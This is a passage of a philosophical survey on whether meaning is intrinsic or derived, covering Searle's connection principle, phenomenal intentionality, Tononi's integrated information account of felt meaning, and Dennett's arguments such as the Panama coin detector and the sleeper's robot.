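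One measure they suggest for this is effective information. Roughly, we set the system to each of its possible states equally often and measure how much knowing the setting reduces our uncertainty about what happens next. The three-level gate has nine input combinations, of which one gives a high output, one a low output and seven a medium output, so its effective information is about 0.99 bits. If we describe the gate as computing either AND or OR, there are only four combinations, one of which gives a different output from the other three, and the figure is about 0.81 bits. By this measure the best description uses all three levels, and that result doesn't depend on anyone's preferences.

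But the result depends on the measure. To measure how efficiently the inputs determine the output, we can divide each figure by the number of bits needed to specify the inputs. The three-level description then scores about 0.31, while AND and OR tie at about 0.41.

Ma and Kanai claim only that, given a well-supported partition and a measure, there is a fact about which grain is right. They accept that different measures can pick out different grains and that a system doesn't select its own boundaries. Their claim doesn't guarantee that a system performs just one computation, but it is enough to answer Lerchner, whose argument requires that the choice of partition be as arbitrary as the choice of label. A scientist can discover that she chose the wrong interventions, but not that 5 volts was really "0". This difference remains even if, as Lerchner could say, deciding which interventions count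 already imposes an alphabet.

### Whether a type needs an interpreter

Bishop and Nasuto still think computation needs an interpreter. Against Piccinini and other mechanists, they argue that physical facts alone don't determine where a system ends, what counts as its input and output, or which of its states count as the same. In response to an earlier manuscript of Kanai's, they grant that voltages affect one another whether or not anyone describes them. But "the right causal organisation" is a type that physically different systems can belong to, and they say someone has to identify which systems do.

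Physics doesn't determine whether an engineer should count a keyboard as part of a computer or as a source of its input. But the two descriptions don't conflict, since both imply the same result when someone presses a key. A bigger problem is that the argument about types applies to every general term. Hearts beat without an interpreter, even though people have to decide which things to call hearts. Bishop and Nasuto think that consciousness depends on the way living things continually produce and repair their own parts. Things that do this also form a type, which includes both bacteria and whales. If belonging to a type required an interpreter, being alive would require one too. They say they identify each instance of consciousness with a particular physical process, not consciousness in general with one type of process. But they still need a type to say which processes are relevant.

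The rest of their reply to Kanai is about consciousness. They argue that two systems could have the same causal organisation even if only one had anything at stake in continuing to exist, and that only this system could be conscious. This may be a good objection to the view that causal organisation is enough for consciousness, but it gives no reason to think that computation depends on an observer. Ma and Kanai don't claim that causal organisation is enough, only that a computation must be independent of observers to matter to consciousness.

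Bishop's older argument, "Dancing with Pixies", also concerns consciousness. If running the right program were enough for consciousness, and rocks ran every program, then rocks would be conscious. The argument depends on Putnam's way of grouping a rock's states, so it fails if Chalmers is right about what implementation requires.

Having something at stake may matter to meaning as well as to consciousness. Bishop and Nasuto adopt a proposal by the American philosopher Mark Bickhard, on which a representation is correct if acting on it helps the system to maintain itself, and incorrect if it doesn't. No observer has to set this standard. But it gives the wrong result when a mistake is lucky. A mouse that mistakes a harmless shadow for a predator and runs away may find food where it hides, but its state was still wrong. To avoid this, Bickhard's proposal would have to appeal to what normally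 helps the mouse, as Millikan's theory does. Neither theory requires the mouse to be conscious for its state to be right or wrong.

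## Consciousness as the source of meaning

Theories based on causes or functions allow a state to be about something even if its owner feels nothing. Some philosophers and neuroscientists think this leaves out what makes a thought mean something *to* the thinker. They hold that only experience has meaning of its own, and that anything else with meaning, such as a belief nobody is thinking about at the moment, gets it from some connection with experience. If they are right, Shea's robot can't be right or wrong about where it is, however much it has learned.

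### Searle's connection principle

A man who is fast asleep still believes that Paris is in France. Under the connection principle, which Searle published in 1990, an unconscious state like this belief has content only if it could become conscious.

Searle's argument relies on what he calls aspectual shape, the way a thought presents its object. Tom's thoughts about Cicero and about Tully present the same man in two ways. Searle holds that no fact about neurons, behaviour or surroundings could determine how an unconscious state presents its object, and that only consciousness can. On this view, while Tom is asleep, his belief is about the man *as Cicero* only because it can produce a conscious thought that presents him as Cicero.

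Many states that cognitive scientists describe don't meet this condition. Nobody can become conscious of the early steps by which the visual system finds the edges of objects, so for Searle those steps aren't really about edges.

According to Fodor and Lepore in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, Searle's whole argument is that he can't think of anything other than potential consciousness to distinguish original aboutness from the fake kind. A causal theorist could suggest instead that Tom has two separate states, one that the name "Cicero" triggers and one that "Tully" triggers, and that what he learns through one has no effect on the other.

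"Could become conscious" is also hard to define. If the principle allows any imaginable change to the brain, it may exclude nothing. But if it requires that a person be able to bring the state to mind at will, it excludes a memory she has temporarily lost after a blow to the head.

*Searle's unconscious mind* (2000) raises a different problem. Suppose a woman who is thinking about dinner picks up her umbrella because she believes it will rain. On Searle's view, her belief is then only a brain state that could cause a conscious thought about rain. Since she had no such thought, it is unclear how the belief's being *about rain* explains what she did. Searle can say that abilities explain things too, as a glass's fragility explains why it broke. But the ability to produce a conscious thought seems to be the wrong ability to explain why she picked up the umbrella.

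In *Consciousness and accessibility*, Block doubts that many cognitive scientists care whether deeply unconscious states count as mental. They can use a rat's place cells to explain its route either way. But Searle's claim is also about content. If a rat takes a bad route because its place cells link distant places as neighbours, something in the rat seems to misrepresent the world.

### Experience that presents a world

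Searle's principle belongs to a wider programme based on phenomenal intentionality, the aboutness that a state has purely because of what it is like to be in that state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) distinguishes three claims. The weak claim, which a causal theorist could accept, is that some states have this kind of aboutness. The moderate claim, which most defenders of the programme make, is that all other aboutness depends on it at least in part. The strong claim, which Angela Mendelovici defends, is that there is no other aboutness. Even the strong claim concerns only actual states, so it doesn't rule out a possible being with content but no experience.

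The philosophers Terence Horgan and John Tienson gave a well-known argument for phenomenal intentionality in 2002. Suppose someone sees a red pen on a table, with a chair behind it. The redness appears to belong to the pen, and the pen appears to be at a certain place in a room. Nobody could have an experience that felt exactly like this without things seeming to be arranged that way. Horgan and Tienson add that conscious thoughts and desires also feel a certain way, and that this feel is inseparable from their content.

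They then consider two beings whose experiences feel exactly alike throughout their lives. Both seem to see the same things and feel the same inclination to accept what they see, so they share beliefs about their surroundings. These shared beliefs, together with the feel of other thoughts, such as wondering whether to cook meatloaf for dinner, give them many more beliefs in common.

A related argument imagines a brain in a vat, to which a computer sends the same signals that a woman's brain receives as she sips a frappé on a beach. Both seem to believe they are on a beach, though only one is right, and the brain in the vat has never had causal contact with a beach. The philosopher Robert Wilson objects that such intuitions depend on theory and that many opponents will reject them. Someone who accepts Putnam's argument about Twin Earth may well say that the brain's thoughts are about the computer's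 signals.

Causal theories also have trouble with things that don't exist. Uriah Kriegel points out that we can think about Bigfoot, although nobody can stand in a relation to something that doesn't exist. He concludes that thinking about a thing is being in a certain kind of state, not standing in a relation to the thing, and he suggests that this state is an experience. Other defenders of phenomenal intentionality hold instead that experience relates us to abstract properties, such as being large and hairy, which exist even if nothing has all of them.

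### Whether a thought has its own feel

Causal theories couldn't explain why the farmer's state COW means a cow rather than an undetached part of one. Many defenders of phenomenal intentionality answer that thinking of an animal feels different from thinking of its undetached parts, and that meaning "plus" feels different from meaning "quus". If they are right, experience determines what a thought means in cases where causes and behaviour don't.

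For consciousness to be the source of meaning, thoughts must have a feel beyond that of the mental pictures and inner speech that accompany them. Horgan and Tienson cite as evidence the sentence "Visiting relatives can be boring", which can be about going to see relatives or about relatives who come to stay. A reader may hear the same words in her head either way, yet the two readings seem to feel different. Kriegel imagines two languages with identical words, where the same passage describes a distant war in one and tells a bedtime story in the other.

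Critics reply that the listeners may have different pictures in mind, or different emotions. To rule this out, Mendelovici uses the chiliagon, a figure with a thousand sides, and the megagon, which has a million. Both look like circles. Suppose a woman who wrongly calls chiliagons "megagons" looks at a chiliagon while a better-informed friend looks at a megagon. They see much the same shape and say the same word to themselves, but they think of different shapes. If their thoughts feel different, neither the word nor the picture explains it. But nobody can directly compare the two women's feelings, so the case will persuade only those who already expect a difference. Mendelovici herself thinks that what thoughts feel like is not rich enough to determine all the content we ordinarily attribute to them.

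Wilson tried the experiment on himself. He thought that George Bush was president while he had one of Bush's televised speeches in mind. After doodling and wandering round the room, he had the same thought again and noticed no distinctive feel. Defenders can accept that thoughts with the same content may feel different, but they must also say that Wilson's second thought had a feel that he missed.

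Even if meaning plus has a feel, it is hard to see how that feel could make 125 the right answer to a sum the woman has never considered. The argument also implies that experience is something over and above the physical facts, since it claims that experience settles what she means while all the physical facts together leave it open. Adam Pautz, who defends phenomenal intentionality on other grounds, objects to the argument for this reason.

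The programme does better with colour. Causal theories are hard to reconcile with the possibility that tomatoes are not really red. A defender of phenomenal intentionality can say that the experience of seeing a tomato represents a simple quality spread over its surface, whether or not anything has that quality.

### Beliefs and perceptions that nobody feels

The sleeping man's belief about Paris doesn't feel like anything. Mendelovici and some others conclude that it is only a readiness to have conscious thoughts about Paris, not really a state with content. Searle says that the readiness itself has content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that this disagreement may be partly about words.

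The British philosopher Christopher Peacocke describes a harder kind of case, in which a manager sincerely judges that women are as able as men whenever he considers the question, but regularly gives the difficult work to less qualified men. We would naturally say that he has an unconscious sexist belief. His conscious thoughts can't be the source of that belief's content, because they all contradict it.

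Kriegel answers that an unconscious state has whatever content an ideal interpreter would ascribe to it. This interpreter is perfectly rational and knows all the other facts, including how the manager behaves. The interpreter doesn't have to exist, so the content would be the same without any actual readers. But if the facts about the manager determine what content any such interpreter would ascribe, those facts could give his state its content without the interpreter.

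Perception raises the same difficulty. A visual pathway called the dorsal stream helps guide a hand towards a cup, apparently without contributing to what the person experiences. If a state in this pathway registers the cup as narrower than it is, the fingers may open too little, and on a theory like Shea's, the state misrepresents the cup.

Searle would deny that the state has any content. Mendelovici points out that both sides agree about what such states do and what they correlate with, and that it can be useful to treat them *as if* they represented things. David Bourget and David Pitt suggest instead that some of them may be experiences we are unaware of having. Their suggestion would save the theory but would be very hard to test. Mendelovici's reply is better, although she still needs to explain why a state that tracks a cup's width, guides the hand and can be too high or too low isn't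 about the width.

### Tononi's camera

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi also ties meaning to experience, but starts from a theory of consciousness. In *An information integration theory of consciousness*, Tononi (2004) asks why a person sees light when a blank screen turns on, while a photodiode, a simple light sensor, presumably doesn't. The photodiode has only two states, so its response carries one bit of information. The person's state is one of an enormous number, because every frame of every possible film would have produced a different state.

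A large number of states isn't enough, however. Tononi imagines a camera chip with a million photodiodes, each either on or off. The chip has 2^1,000,000 possible states and would enter a different one for each frame of a film, but nobody thinks it sees the film. Tononi's explanation is that the photodiodes don't interact. If someone cut the chip into a million separate sensors, the camera would perform exactly as before. An observer can treat the chip as one thing with many states, but it is just as much a million things with two states each, so there is no single image for the camera.

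To measure how far a system forms a whole, Tononi divides it into two parts. He sets one part at random, measures how much this affects the other, and then repeats this in the opposite direction. The system's integrated information, Φ (phi), is the sum of the two effects for the division where the parts affect each other least, allowing for their size. Suppose each of two switches copies the other's last position. Setting either one at random determines the other's next position, which gives 1 bit in each direction, so Φ is 2 bits. Φ is 0 for two photodiodes on the camera chip, and also for the whole chip. Tononi proposes that Φ measures how much consciousness a system has.

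*From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, which presents a later version of integrated information theory, describes a light detector with two parts. When the first part turns on, it activates the second, which makes the first more sensitive to light at the next step. Under this version of the theory, the feedback makes the device minimally conscious, while a chip with a million photodiodes is not conscious.

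The theory also explains an experience's meaning in terms of the contrasts a system can draw. Balduzzi and Tononi (2009), in *Qualia*, argue that "light" means a great deal to us because we can distinguish light from darkness, from each colour and shape, and from sounds. A photodiode can't distinguish light from heat, so in their view nothing within it makes its state about light rather than temperature. A causal theorist will reply that the state means light because light triggers the photodiode and heat doesn't. The two sides use different standards, since Balduzzi and Tononi count a difference as part of a state's meaning only if the system itself can draw it.

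### Meaning as a cause-effect structure

Mayner, Juel and Tononi (2024) argue in *Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching* that what an experience means is the same as how it feels, and that both are identical to what they call a cause-effect structure. To find this structure, they work out what the present state of each group of units in the system implies about the system's own previous and next states. A group counts if it implies something that its parts, taken separately, don't. The structure consists of all these causes and effects and the ways they overlap. The same state has the same structure whether it arises in a dream or because of something the person sees.

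A stimulus therefore only *triggers* a meaning. Mayner and colleagues measure how far it does so with a triggering coefficient:

*t* = log₂(*p*/*q*) ÷ log₂(1/*q*)

Here *p* is the probability of a group's state given the stimulus, and *q* is its average probability over all possible stimuli. If the stimulus doesn't raise the probability, *t* is 0, and if it makes the state certain, *t* is 1. In one of their simulations, a stimulus raised a unit's probability of being on from about 0.44 to about 0.87, so *t* was 0.83.

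One study compared two simulated networks of 13 units each. In one, the middle layer detects short unbroken segments, such as 01110 or 01100. In the other, it detects an odd number of active points around a centre, such as 01110 or 00100. When both networks receive 01110, the same units turn on. But the networks would have responded differently to 01100, so their cause-effect structures differ, and according to integrated information theory the same stimulus therefore has a different meaning for each. A recording of which units are active would not show this difference.

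Mayner and colleagues call such meaning intrinsic. They mean that it is unborrowed, that the system's present internal causal structure fully determines it, and that it is identical to a feeling. We can call it *felt meaning* to distinguish it from meaning that is merely unborrowed. The unborrowed content of a thought about water may depend on the liquid in the thinker's rivers, but its felt meaning depends on nothing outside her. The learned state *r* in Shea's robot may have unborrowed content but no felt meaning.

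*A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) describes a simulated evolution experiment in which artificial creatures had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. Of 50 populations, 13 evolved perfect performance. Six of these had networks with feedback, and the other seven had networks that passed signals in one direction only. The one-way networks have a Φ of 0, so Albantakis holds that nothing can be meaningful *for* them, although they do the task equally well. On a theory that bases meaning on function, the two kinds of network have the same history of success, and feedback by itself makes no difference to whether their states have content.

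Albantakis objects that measures of representation depend on an investigator, who must first choose which features of the environment to look for. An investigator also chooses which correlations between smoking and cancer to measure, but the disease doesn't depend on her choice. Shea can reply that the relevant correlation is the one that explains why the creature catches the right blocks.

### Being right or wrong about the world

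Mayner and colleagues put their segment-detecting network in three simulated environments. In the first, a single source produced segments three points long. In the second, the sources produced only segments two points long, which sometimes overlapped and looked like a longer one. In the third, every stimulus was random noise. When the stimulus was 01110, the network could enter the same state in all three environments, so the felt meaning would be the same, although only the first environment contained anything for the longer segment to represent.

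If a feeling is identical to a structure, it is hard to say what would count as a mistake. The identity may explain why seeing a segment feels different from seeing a dot, but the structure is equally real whether or not there is a segment in the outside world.

The philosopher Charles Siewert thinks that the conscious character of an experience is enough to make it accurate or inaccurate, without any added interpretation. If it looks to someone as if there is an X-shaped thing in front of her, she is right if there is one and wrong if there isn't. Papineau disagrees. According to Mendelovici (2023) in *Truth and Content in Sensory Experience*, Papineau accepts that experiences correlate with things in the world but denies that their conscious character alone gives them conditions for being true. Siewert's argument seems compelling partly because he describes the experience as its *looking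 as if* something were so, which already mentions a way the world could be. Papineau can say that the conscious character and this content are separate, even if they always occur together in us.

Mayner and colleagues don't claim that felt meaning always refers to something. They compare the link between an experience and its surroundings to an adaptation, an interpretation that works well enough because evolution and learning have shaped the brain. This gives a standard of success, but one that comes from the brain's history, as in Millikan's theory.

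Twin Earth raises a similar problem. A woman on Earth and her counterpart may have experiences that feel exactly alike while one thinks about H₂O and the other about XYZ. Siewert and Katalin Farkas reply that the two thoughts have the same content, roughly that the clear, drinkable liquid *around here* is wet, and that only the setting differs. Horgan, Tienson and Brian Loar say that each thought has two contents, one determined by how it feels and another that also depends on the thinker's surroundings. The second reply fits better with the natural view that the women are thinking about different liquids, but it brings causal links back into the explanation of content.

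### What follows for computers

In *Shannon information and integrated information*, Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2024) imagine two computer programs that exchange messages as two people might. The messages arrive perfectly, but the authors hold that they mean nothing to either machine, because ordinary computers have the wrong internal organisation to feel anything. Lerchner reached a similar conclusion by arguing that symbols need a conscious mapmaker. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi's argument instead concerns how a machine's parts affect one another, so it doesn't apply to every possible machine. Tononi wrote in 2004 that it should be possible to build conscious artefacts.

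This conclusion depends on integrated information theory, and critics question the theory's foundations. *The Problem with Phi* argues that only Tononi's intuition supports the idea that consciousness depends on the alternatives a system rules out. We already assume that the photodiode and the camera are unconscious, so these examples can't show that the theory correctly explains why they are.

Zaeemzadeh and Tononi reply that we can test the theory on our own consciousness. The cerebellum has about four times as many neurons as the cerebral cortex, yet surgeons can remove it without much change in what a person experiences. The theory explains this by the cerebellum's modular, one-way wiring. It also explains why experience fades in dreamless sleep, when neurons remain active but interact less effectively. These facts are good evidence that integration matters in human brains, but weaker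 evidence about computers, which differ from brains in many other ways and whose experiences, if any, we can't check against our own.

If computers feel nothing, we can conclude that their states have no intrinsic meaning only if experience is the sole source of such meaning. Integrated information theory defines meaning as feeling, but that definition doesn't establish that experience is the only source. Someone could accept the theory's whole account of consciousness and still think that a rat's place cells can misrepresent a route, whether or not the rat feels anything. That person could still ask what a computer's states are about.

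## The denial that any meaning is intrinsic

Philosophers who explain meaning by causes, functions or consciousness disagree about where intrinsic meaning comes from, but most of them assume that it exists. Dennett denies this. He thinks that people's thoughts have no more intrinsic meaning than their maps and books do.

### The regress argument

The usual reason for believing in intrinsic meaning is that borrowing has to stop somewhere:

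1. Some things have meaning.
2. If a thing's meaning is derivative, it borrows that meaning from something else that has meaning.
3. Borrowing can't go on for ever or in a circle.
4. So something has meaning that it doesn't borrow.

Suppose a machine prints "two tablets a day" on a medicine bottle. The printed words get their meaning from a computer file, which a pharmacist typed from a doctor's note. Any further files or notes in the chain would also get their meaning from something else. The words are about tablets because the doctor meant something by the note.

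The chain can't be endless, because thinkers have existed for only a limited time. If marks only define one another in a circle, they are like Harnad's Chinese dictionary, which is useless to someone who has nothing else. Brandom might accept a different sort of circle, in which people's claims get their content from one another within a shared practice. But then the practice as a whole has meaning that it doesn't get from anything else, so the conclusion still holds.

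However, the regress argument doesn't establish that mental states are the source of all meaning, because the unborrowed meaning could belong to a community, a frog or a robot. Dennett and Haugeland describe the mental-source view as a common one, on which books and pictures are like artificial extensions of the mind.

It also doesn't follow that there was a first state with meaning. By the same reasoning, every cat has a cat for a mother, but cats haven't always existed, so some cat must have had a mother that wasn't a cat. In fact the ancestors of cats became more catlike by small steps, and no generation was the first to contain a cat. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, Dennett (1995) compares the search for the moment when real meaning begins to the search for the first member of a species. He holds that meaning emerges gradually from processes that have none. That may well be true, but it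 is no reason to deny that some meaning is unborrowed, just as the lack of a first cat is no reason to deny that there are cats.

### The coin detector in Panama

Dennett begins his attack on intrinsic meaning with a drinks machine that accepts US quarters and, sometimes, slugs. He calls its coin detector a "two-bitser" and uses "Q" for the state the detector is in when it accepts a coin. His opponents agree with him that Q means "quarter" only because of what people want from the machine.

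Suppose someone now ships the detector to Panama. From 1966 to 1984, mints in the United States struck Panama's quarter-balboa from the same stock as the US quarter. The coins have different designs but the same weight, thickness, diameter and metal, so an ordinary detector can't tell them apart. In Panama the detector goes into the same physical state as before, in response to the same objects, but different responses count as mistakes.

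| Object that the detector accepts | In the United States | In Panama |
|---|---|---|
| US quarter | Correct | Mistake |
| Quarter-balboa | Mistake | Correct |
| Metal slug | Mistake | Mistake |

Dennett asks when the change happens. He supposes that the detector has a counter that reads 1,435,792 after ten years in the United States, and that the next coin is its first quarter-balboa. Accepting that coin could be the detector's first success in its new job or its last mistake in the old one.

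Dennett and Haugeland think the answer depends on why the detector is there. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, it gets its first coin right, even if nobody reset the counter. If it arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, but later ones mean "quarter-balboa" once people value it for detecting those coins. Nothing inside the detector distinguishes it from one that the Panamanian government specially ordered.

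In Dennett's version, the new users may fall into the habit of relying on the detector without ever planning to use it. He thinks this is a problem for Searle because, he says, Searle derives an artefact's functions from its creators' intentions. But Searle also allows that an object can function as a chair because people use it as one, so he can say the same about the detector.

### Flies, horses and marsh gas

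The dispute starts when Dennett applies the same reasoning to animals and people. He imagines that scientists rescue the last frogs of a fly-eating species and put them in a zoo without flies. The keepers flick food pellets past the frogs, which snap at them and thrive. Frogs whose eyes detect pellets better leave more offspring. Eventually no living frog has seen a fly, and selection has favoured the frogs' eyes for detecting pellets.

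It would be odd to insist that the frogs' visual state still means "fly". But Dennett thinks it is a mistake to ask exactly when the meaning changed. He adds that evolution can give a detector a new purpose only if individual detectors already differ, for no useful reason, in what triggers them. So Dennett thinks the evolution of meaning requires the indeterminacy of content that Fodor sees as a flaw in evolutionary theories.

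What counts as a mistake for the coin detector changes as soon as its owners change their minds, but the frogs don't depend on their keepers in this way. If the zookeepers wrongly came to believe that their pellets were flies, the frogs' states would still mean what they meant before, because the pellets fed the frogs' ancestors whatever the keepers thought. The frogs therefore pass the test of changing the readers, which the detector fails. Dennett uses "selected" for both cases, which makes them seem more alike than they are.

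Dennett next considers a person, Jones. In Dennett and Haugeland's version, someone takes Jones to a version of Twin Earth that has no horses, only "schmorses", which look like horses but aren't. Jones sees one and thinks it is a horse. Dennett and Haugeland say that Fodor, Searle, Dretske, Burge and Kripke all believe there is a fact about what Jones's state really means, whether or not anyone can discover it.

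Dennett replies that whether Jones's thought is true depends on what his concept of a horse was like before the journey. The thought is false if he used "horse" for a single biological species, but true if he used it for anything with a certain appearance, just as it would be true to call a table on Twin Earth a table. But Jones may never have thought about species, in which case Dennett holds that no fact makes either answer right.

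Dennett gives another example in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), where he imagines a tribe who use the word "glug" for an explosive gas in their marshes. All the glug they have encountered is methane. When visitors show them acetylene, another gas made of hydrogen and carbon, they call that glug too. Nothing in their past behaviour or present dispositions determines whether "glug" means methane or any gas made of hydrogen and carbon. Lessons in chemistry would force them to settle on one meaning, but Dennett doubts there was any fact about which they meant before.

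These examples are good evidence that content can be imprecise, but not that it is derivative. If the gas in the marsh were nitrogen, the tribe's belief that the marsh contained glug would be false on either reading. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) notes that Dennett repeatedly infers that a creature's thoughts are indeterminate because they are derivative, an inference Bennett sees nothing to justify. Bennett also suggests that even a strict follower of Descartes could admit that some thoughts are vague.

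### The sleeper and the robot

Dennett's opponents think a person differs from a coin detector because no artefact could have meaning of its own. To test this, Dennett tells a story about a woman who wants to see the year 2401 and plans to sleep until then in a capsule that keeps her body a few degrees above absolute zero. The capsule needs protection and energy for four centuries, and she can't count on her distant descendants to provide them. A fixed building couldn't move if someone decided to build a motorway there. So she puts the capsule inside a giant robot, which can move away from danger and look for energy and spare parts.

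The sleeper can't steer the robot, so the robot has to make its own plans. It must also deal with other sleepers' robots, which may cooperate with it or try to exploit it. Over the centuries it forms goals that the sleeper couldn't have foreseen. Another robot might even persuade it to stop protecting her.

If no artefact can have more than derivative meaning, then everything the robot's states mean comes from the sleeper, even if its projects now have little to do with her. Dennett argues that anyone who accepts this must accept a similar conclusion about people. He follows the British biologist Richard Dawkins, who described human bodies as survival machines that evolved to preserve genes. On this view, we stand to our genes as the robot stands to the sleeper. So either the robot's states can come to have real meaning, or our own states have only the meaning they derive from our genes,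 which Dennett calls the "Unmeant Meaners".

Dennett recommends the first option. The robot owes its existence to someone else's project, but so do we, and it has become independent by solving its own problems. He says the robot's meaning would be exactly as real as ours.

This is a strong argument against the view that an artefact's meaning must always belong to its maker. When the robot learns in its third century to avoid a rival that nobody had heard of in the first, the sleeper's original wishes can't plausibly explain why the robot's state is about that rival. Someone could accept this and still believe in intrinsic meaning by saying that the robot has acquired some.

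Dretske took roughly that position, telling Dennett that an artefact could acquire original aboutness but couldn't have it at the moment of its creation. Dennett objects that there is no threshold at which derivative meaning becomes original. He also thinks that a system's ability to respond flexibly to new situations matters more than its past, and he treats that past as a symptom of the ability. If so, an exact copy of the old robot would have meaning of its own from its first day, which Shea's theory denies.

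### Whether natural selection has meanings to lend

The comparison with genes is less convincing. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett writes that he was dumbfounded when philosophers dismissed his claim that we are survival machines for our genes, since the biology behind it wasn't controversial. But someone can accept all the biology and still doubt that our thoughts derive their meaning from our genes. The sleeper wanted to reach 2401 and could tell engineers what she wanted, but genes don't want anything, so they have no meaning to pass on to our thoughts.

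*Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?* (Nanay 2006) quotes a passage in which Dennett insists that the aboutness of natural selection is "just as real" as ours and only harder to notice, because selection works so slowly and on such a large scale. This leads to a dilemma. If natural selection literally has purposes, it has meaning that isn't derived from anything else, and the conclusion of the regress argument is true. If selection only behaves *as if* it had purposes, it has no meaning to pass on, and whatever meaning it produces is underived.

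Neander's definitions give the same result. She counts aboutness as derived only if it comes from other aboutness that exists independently. Original aboutness can be a basic feature of the universe or arise from natural facts that involve no aboutness. Meaning that comes from blind selection is therefore original.

Bennett also separates two ideas that Dennett tends to combine. The first, which Bennett accepts, is that an animal's beliefs depend on how it relates to its surroundings. The second is that a thing's aboutness must always derive from the purposes of something else, such as a machine's owner or "Mother Nature". Bennett suspects that Dennett is confident of the second idea partly because he is sure that people who deny both are wrong. Bennett adds that people ascribed beliefs to one another for centuries before anyone thought of evolution. This is a good objection if Dennett's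 claim is about our *concept* of belief. It doesn't rule out that beliefs in fact depend on evolution, since people also talked about water for centuries before they knew it was H₂O.

Adams and Aizawa, the critics who raised the problem of the electrode for Fodor's theory, find four claims in Dennett's writing on the subject:

- People have no original meaning.
- People have only derivative meaning.
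- There is no distinction between original and derivative meaning.
- There is no such thing as original meaning.

They argue that he establishes none of these for the contents of thoughts. The claims are also hard to reconcile. If people derive their meaning from genes that have it originally, then original meaning exists. If there is no distinction between original and derivative meaning, it makes little sense to say that people have only the derivative sort.

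Adams and Aizawa also appeal to a lone thinker, who has no community to give her thoughts meaning but could apparently still think. The example counts against the view that all thoughts get their content from social conventions. It has less force against Dennett, because natural selection could still have shaped the lone thinker's brain.

Nanay criticises Dennett's comparison on biological grounds. He points out that something can help explain a feature without making that feature derivative. His shirt is white partly because he avoided dripping coffee on it that morning, but its colour isn't derivative. When people call a computer's meaning derivative, he says, they imply that the programmer's design is enough to explain what the computer's states are supposed to do. For the comparison to work, natural selection must explain our minds just as fully.

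Nanay doubts that it can. A designer's plan for a type of corkscrew explains the function of any corkscrew of that type. Similarly, if selection favoured past hearts for pumping blood, this explains the function of a heart today only if both belong to the same type. He considers three ways to say what makes them the same type:

- *Function.* This would be circular, because function is what we wanted to explain.
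- *Shape.* This would leave out malformed hearts, and the hearts of fish differ in structure from those of mammals.
- *Descent.* This would put an eagle's wing in the same type as an ancient amphibian's foreleg, because the genes for one are copies of the genes for the other.

Someone might reply that only recent ancestors count. Nanay answers that we can't say what "recent" means without mentioning function, since we would group the eagle's eye with the amphibian's. A defender of functions could avoid sorting organs into types by saying that an organ is for pumping if it descends from organs that persisted, over the latest generations, because they pumped. If this reply fails, Nanay's objection threatens every theory that explains content by natural selection, including Millikan's. The simpler objection, that selection has no meanings of its own, threatens only Dennett's claim that we borrow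 ours from it.

### A list on paper and a list in the head

Dennett also has an argument about shopping lists, which doesn't mention genes. A woman who needs leeks and rice can write a list or just remember what to buy. Dennett and Haugeland conclude that whatever stores the items in her brain has exactly the same status as the ink on the paper. In the passage Nanay quotes, Dennett explains that the items on either list mean what they do because of their role in a larger scheme of purposes.

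The two lists have a lot in common. Both guide what the woman puts in her basket, and neither would do so without the rest of her. But she has to read the paper list, which is useless to her unless she knows what the letters stand for. Her memory can't need a reader too, or we would have to explain what it meant to that reader, as with the image in the mouse's eye.

The larger scheme of purposes is also the woman's own. Her memory may be about leeks partly because she plans to make soup, but that doesn't mean it gets its content from an outside reader. So the shopping list example shows only that a memory can't mean anything in isolation. Dennett needs the stronger claim that the woman as a whole gets her meaning from somewhere else, and for that he has to rely on natural selection again.

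### Whether interpretation creates the facts

Dennett could escape the dilemma about natural selection by denying that there is any sharp difference between really having purposes and behaving as if one had them, and he does seem to deny this. We adopt what he calls the *intentional stance* when we predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. In *The Intentional Stance*, he argues that when the evidence equally supports two interpretations of a thing's purpose, there is no further fact about which is right. He thinks the same is true of what a thought means.

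Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, object that a stance can neither create facts nor make them disappear. Suppose someone suggests that forests are *for* preventing soil erosion. We could tell a story in which Father Erosion wants to wash the soil away and the Tree Fairy wants to stop him, but telling it can't give forests a function they didn't have. Talk of what Mother Nature had in mind can't give organs functions either. If the history of selection determines what an eye is for, it does so whether or not anyone interprets that history.

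Fodor and Lepore also criticise two rules that an interpreter might follow. Under one, saying that John believes it is raining means saying that he is in the state that would normally make the speaker say "It's raining." They imagine a three-year-old who hears his father talk about the distinction between analytic and synthetic sentences. The child correctly thinks that his father has some belief about it that he, the child, can't express. This rule makes the child's thought contradict itself, because there is nothing he would say if he were in his father's state. But a father can surely have a belief that his son can't express.

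Dennett favours the other rule, which is to treat a creature as largely rational, with mostly true beliefs. He argues that otherwise we could never predict what it will do. Fodor and Lepore answer with a chess player who always falls for a knight fork, a move that attacks two pieces at once. His opponents can predict his mistake without assuming that he plans well, because they know he always makes it. Dennett could say that they still assume he knows the rules and wants to win. But that is an ordinary assumption about the player, which could be false, and it doesn't imply that his beliefs exist only under an interpretation.

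These objections work against anyone who thinks that interpreting a creature *gives* it beliefs. Elsewhere, though, Dennett describes interpretation as finding something already there. In one of his examples, enemies capture two friends and listen to everything they say. The friends agree on a version of Morse code in which a true statement is a dash and a false one is a dot. One of them spells out "no" by saying that birds lay eggs and toads fly, then adding three more truths. The captors may know English and Morse code, but they can't find the pattern unless they can tell which statements are true. Dennett uses the example to argue that people who refuse to consider meaning can't detect some regularities.

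But the pattern was there before any captor noticed it. Bennett therefore thinks that Dennett is more of a realist than his talk of stances suggests, and would like him to drop that talk. Bennett proposes a condition for ascribing beliefs and desires. If an animal waves its tentacles whenever it detects a certain chemical, a simple reflex explains this. If it finds food in many different ways, in response to sights and smells that have nothing else in common, only the idea that it is trying to get food groups these episodes together. A thermostat doesn't meet the condition. Whether an animal meets it is a fact about how the animal behaves and would behave, independent of any interpreter.

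Slors (2015) suggests a similar change. He would base Dennett's theory on the simple directedness that Hutto and Myin call Ur-intentionality, which doesn't depend on anyone ascribing it. He admits that this is awkward, because Ur-intentionality resembles the original intentionality that Dennett rejects.

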